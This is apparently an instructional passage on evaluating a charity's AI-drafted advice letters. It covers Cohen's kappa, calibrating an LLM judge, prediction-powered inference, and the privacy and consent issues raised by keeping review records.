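Agreement of 83% sounds high, but both evaluators accepted most answers, and two people who do that will often agree by accident. The first accepted 80% and the second 90%. If they had accepted answers at random at those rates, they would have agreed 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

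kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.833 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or 0.36. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the table, both evaluators rejected only four of the 14 answers that at least one of them rejected.

Kappa depends on how common rejections are, so it can be low when errors are rare, even if reviewers agree on most items. Suppose two advisers each reject 40 of 1,000 letters, and 20 of those are the same letters. They agree on 96% of the letters, but their kappa is only 0.48. Publishing the counts with kappa lets readers see how often the advisers disagreed.

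The second evaluator agreed with the automatic test on 63% of the answers, but kappa was zero, meaning they agreed no more often than expected by chance. Both could still be useful. The test rejected 20 of the 60 answers, 16 of them because they took too long, and an evaluator who reads only the text can't see a delay. At the charity, two advisers may disagree because one rejects letters for a cold tone and the other only for wrong advice. They need a written definition of an error before anyone can say which of them is right or use their decisions to score a model.

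### Using a model as the judge

Human labels are slow and expensive, so developers often ask a language model to mark the answers. This can extend a small set of human judgements, but it can also conceal how small the set is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) discloses that people had scored only 15 of the 54 items in a test suite for code quality, and that a model calibrated on those scores had labelled the other 39. The paper's results for a judge on this suite therefore mostly measure whether one model agrees with another.

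Like a human checker, a judge misses some wrong letters and flags some correct ones. Suppose it flags 70% of wrong letters and 5% of correct ones. Among the charity's 1,000 daily letters, it flags 28 of the 40 wrong ones and 48 of the 960 correct ones. It therefore flags 7.6% of the letters as wrong, almost double the true figure of 4%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

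true accuracy = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of answers that the judge marks as correct, q₁ is the share of correct answers that it marks as correct, and q₀ is the share of wrong answers that it marks as wrong. For the charity, the share of correct letters is (0.924 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.96, so 4% of the letters are wrong.

To *calibrate* the judge, the charity has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from letters that people have also labelled. Small errors in these estimates matter a good deal. If a calibration sample puts q₁ at 96% instead of 95%, the estimated error rate rises from 4% to about 5.5%. With 200 correct letters in the sample, chance alone could easily shift the estimate of q₁ by one percentage point.

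The charity may not need the judge, since it could estimate the error rate from the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches for seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. In every case, estimating directly from the human labels was more precise, though the strongest judge, Claude Opus 4.6, was almost good enough to help. On an easier benchmark, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

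A judge must be especially accurate to be useful when almost all the letters are right. By Lee and colleagues' formula, if the error rate is 4%, a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong letters must be right about 97% of the time to do better than the human labels alone.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that bases the estimate on human labels and uses the judge only to improve it. Suppose the charity sends 20,000 letters in a month, and the judge reads them all and flags 7.6%. Advisers carefully check a random 500 and find 20 wrong, or 4.0%. The judge flagged 43 of those same 500 letters, or 8.6%.

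The judge flagged a larger share of letters in the sample than in the whole month, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a higher proportion of bad letters. The charity should therefore lower its estimate slightly. The size of the correction depends on how closely the judge's verdicts match the advisers'. With the error rates above, the difference gets a weight of about 0.36, so the estimate becomes 4.0 − 0.36 × (8.6 − 7.6), or about 3.6%.

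The judge flags far too many letters, but it does so both in the sample and in the rest, so the error cancels out. As *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains, a poor judge makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the result. That holds only if the judge is independent of the labelled sample. If the charity has adjusted the judge's instructions to match the advisers' decisions on those 500 letters, it needs a fresh sample.

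According to Gao and colleagues, when people compare two systems, the share of human labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the human and the automatic score differences. The same rule gives a saving of 23% for the charity's judge, whose correlation with the truth is about 0.48, so the 500 labels with the judge give an estimate about as precise as 650 labels without it. That is worthwhile if the judge is cheap to run, but it doesn't replace the advisers. Giving this judge full weight instead of 0.36 would make the estimate less precise than using the human labels alone.

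Using only an AI judge can make estimates look more precise than they are. In Gao and colleagues' translation data, 95% confidence intervals based only on the judge's scores were very narrow but contained the true value about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined the judge's scores with human labels contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those based on human labels alone.

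The labelled letters must also resemble the rest. Suppose the charity calibrates on its risky queue, where 20% of letters are wrong but the judge flags only 18%. The simplest version of the method would add the missing two points to 7.6% and report 9.6% for all letters. Lee and colleagues' formula would still give 4% if the judge marks risky letters as accurately as ordinary ones, which may not be true. Labelling a random sample avoids the problem. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) adds that most of these methods also assume that earlier results do not influence which items people label next. Sending advisers more letters of a certain kind after they find errors in that kind breaks this assumption, though newer versions of the method can allow for it.

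The judge needs a new calibration for each new model, because it may be worse at spotting the new version's errors than the old version's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing one calibration between models without justification. In a close comparison, even a modest remaining bias can make the worse version look better.

### Consent and privacy

A complete review record also contains details of a user's finances, including her payslip, her employer's name, her questions and perhaps an adviser's note about her second job. UK data protection law requires the charity to tell users what it does with their information, to keep no more than it needs, and to delete it when it is no longer needed. Checking the letters the charity sends may not require consent, because the law recognises other grounds, but the charity should still tell users at the start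 that staff may reread their case later. Training a model on the same records, or sending them to another company's judge model, each needs its own explanation and legal basis.

Hu and colleagues describe a survey in which 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee were slightly less satisfied with a reply when they learned that AI had helped to write it, and preferred the shortest disclosure statement. The survey was about the use of AI, so it doesn't show how people feel about a stranger rereading their payslip a year later.

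If the charity asks for permission, the people who agree may differ from those who refuse. People with irregular work or complicated debts might refuse more often, and the test set would then contain too few of the cases that are hardest for the model. The charity can at least compare the two groups on facts it already counts, such as how many people are paid every four weeks.

A fixed test set is useful only if the charity keeps it, which conflicts with deleting the payslips in it. Instead of storing real payslips for years, the charity can rebuild the important ones with a new name, employer and figures, keeping the layout and the four-weekly dates that caused the error. Deleting only the name is not enough if the employer, dates and exact pay could still identify the person. Staff should check that the model still makes the original mistake on the rebuilt payslip, since otherwise the payslip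 doesn't test for that mistake.

The charity can limit who sees the records it has to keep in their original form. Most people who compare model versions need to see only the scores, not the payslips. The Portuguese grant programmes kept processing within the European Union and stored the data on encrypted disks with restricted access.

Recording advisers' times, decisions and results on planted errors is also a form of workplace monitoring, so they should know what the software collects, who can see it and how long the charity keeps it. Most analyses can use codes instead of names, with the key that links them held by someone who does not manage the advisers.
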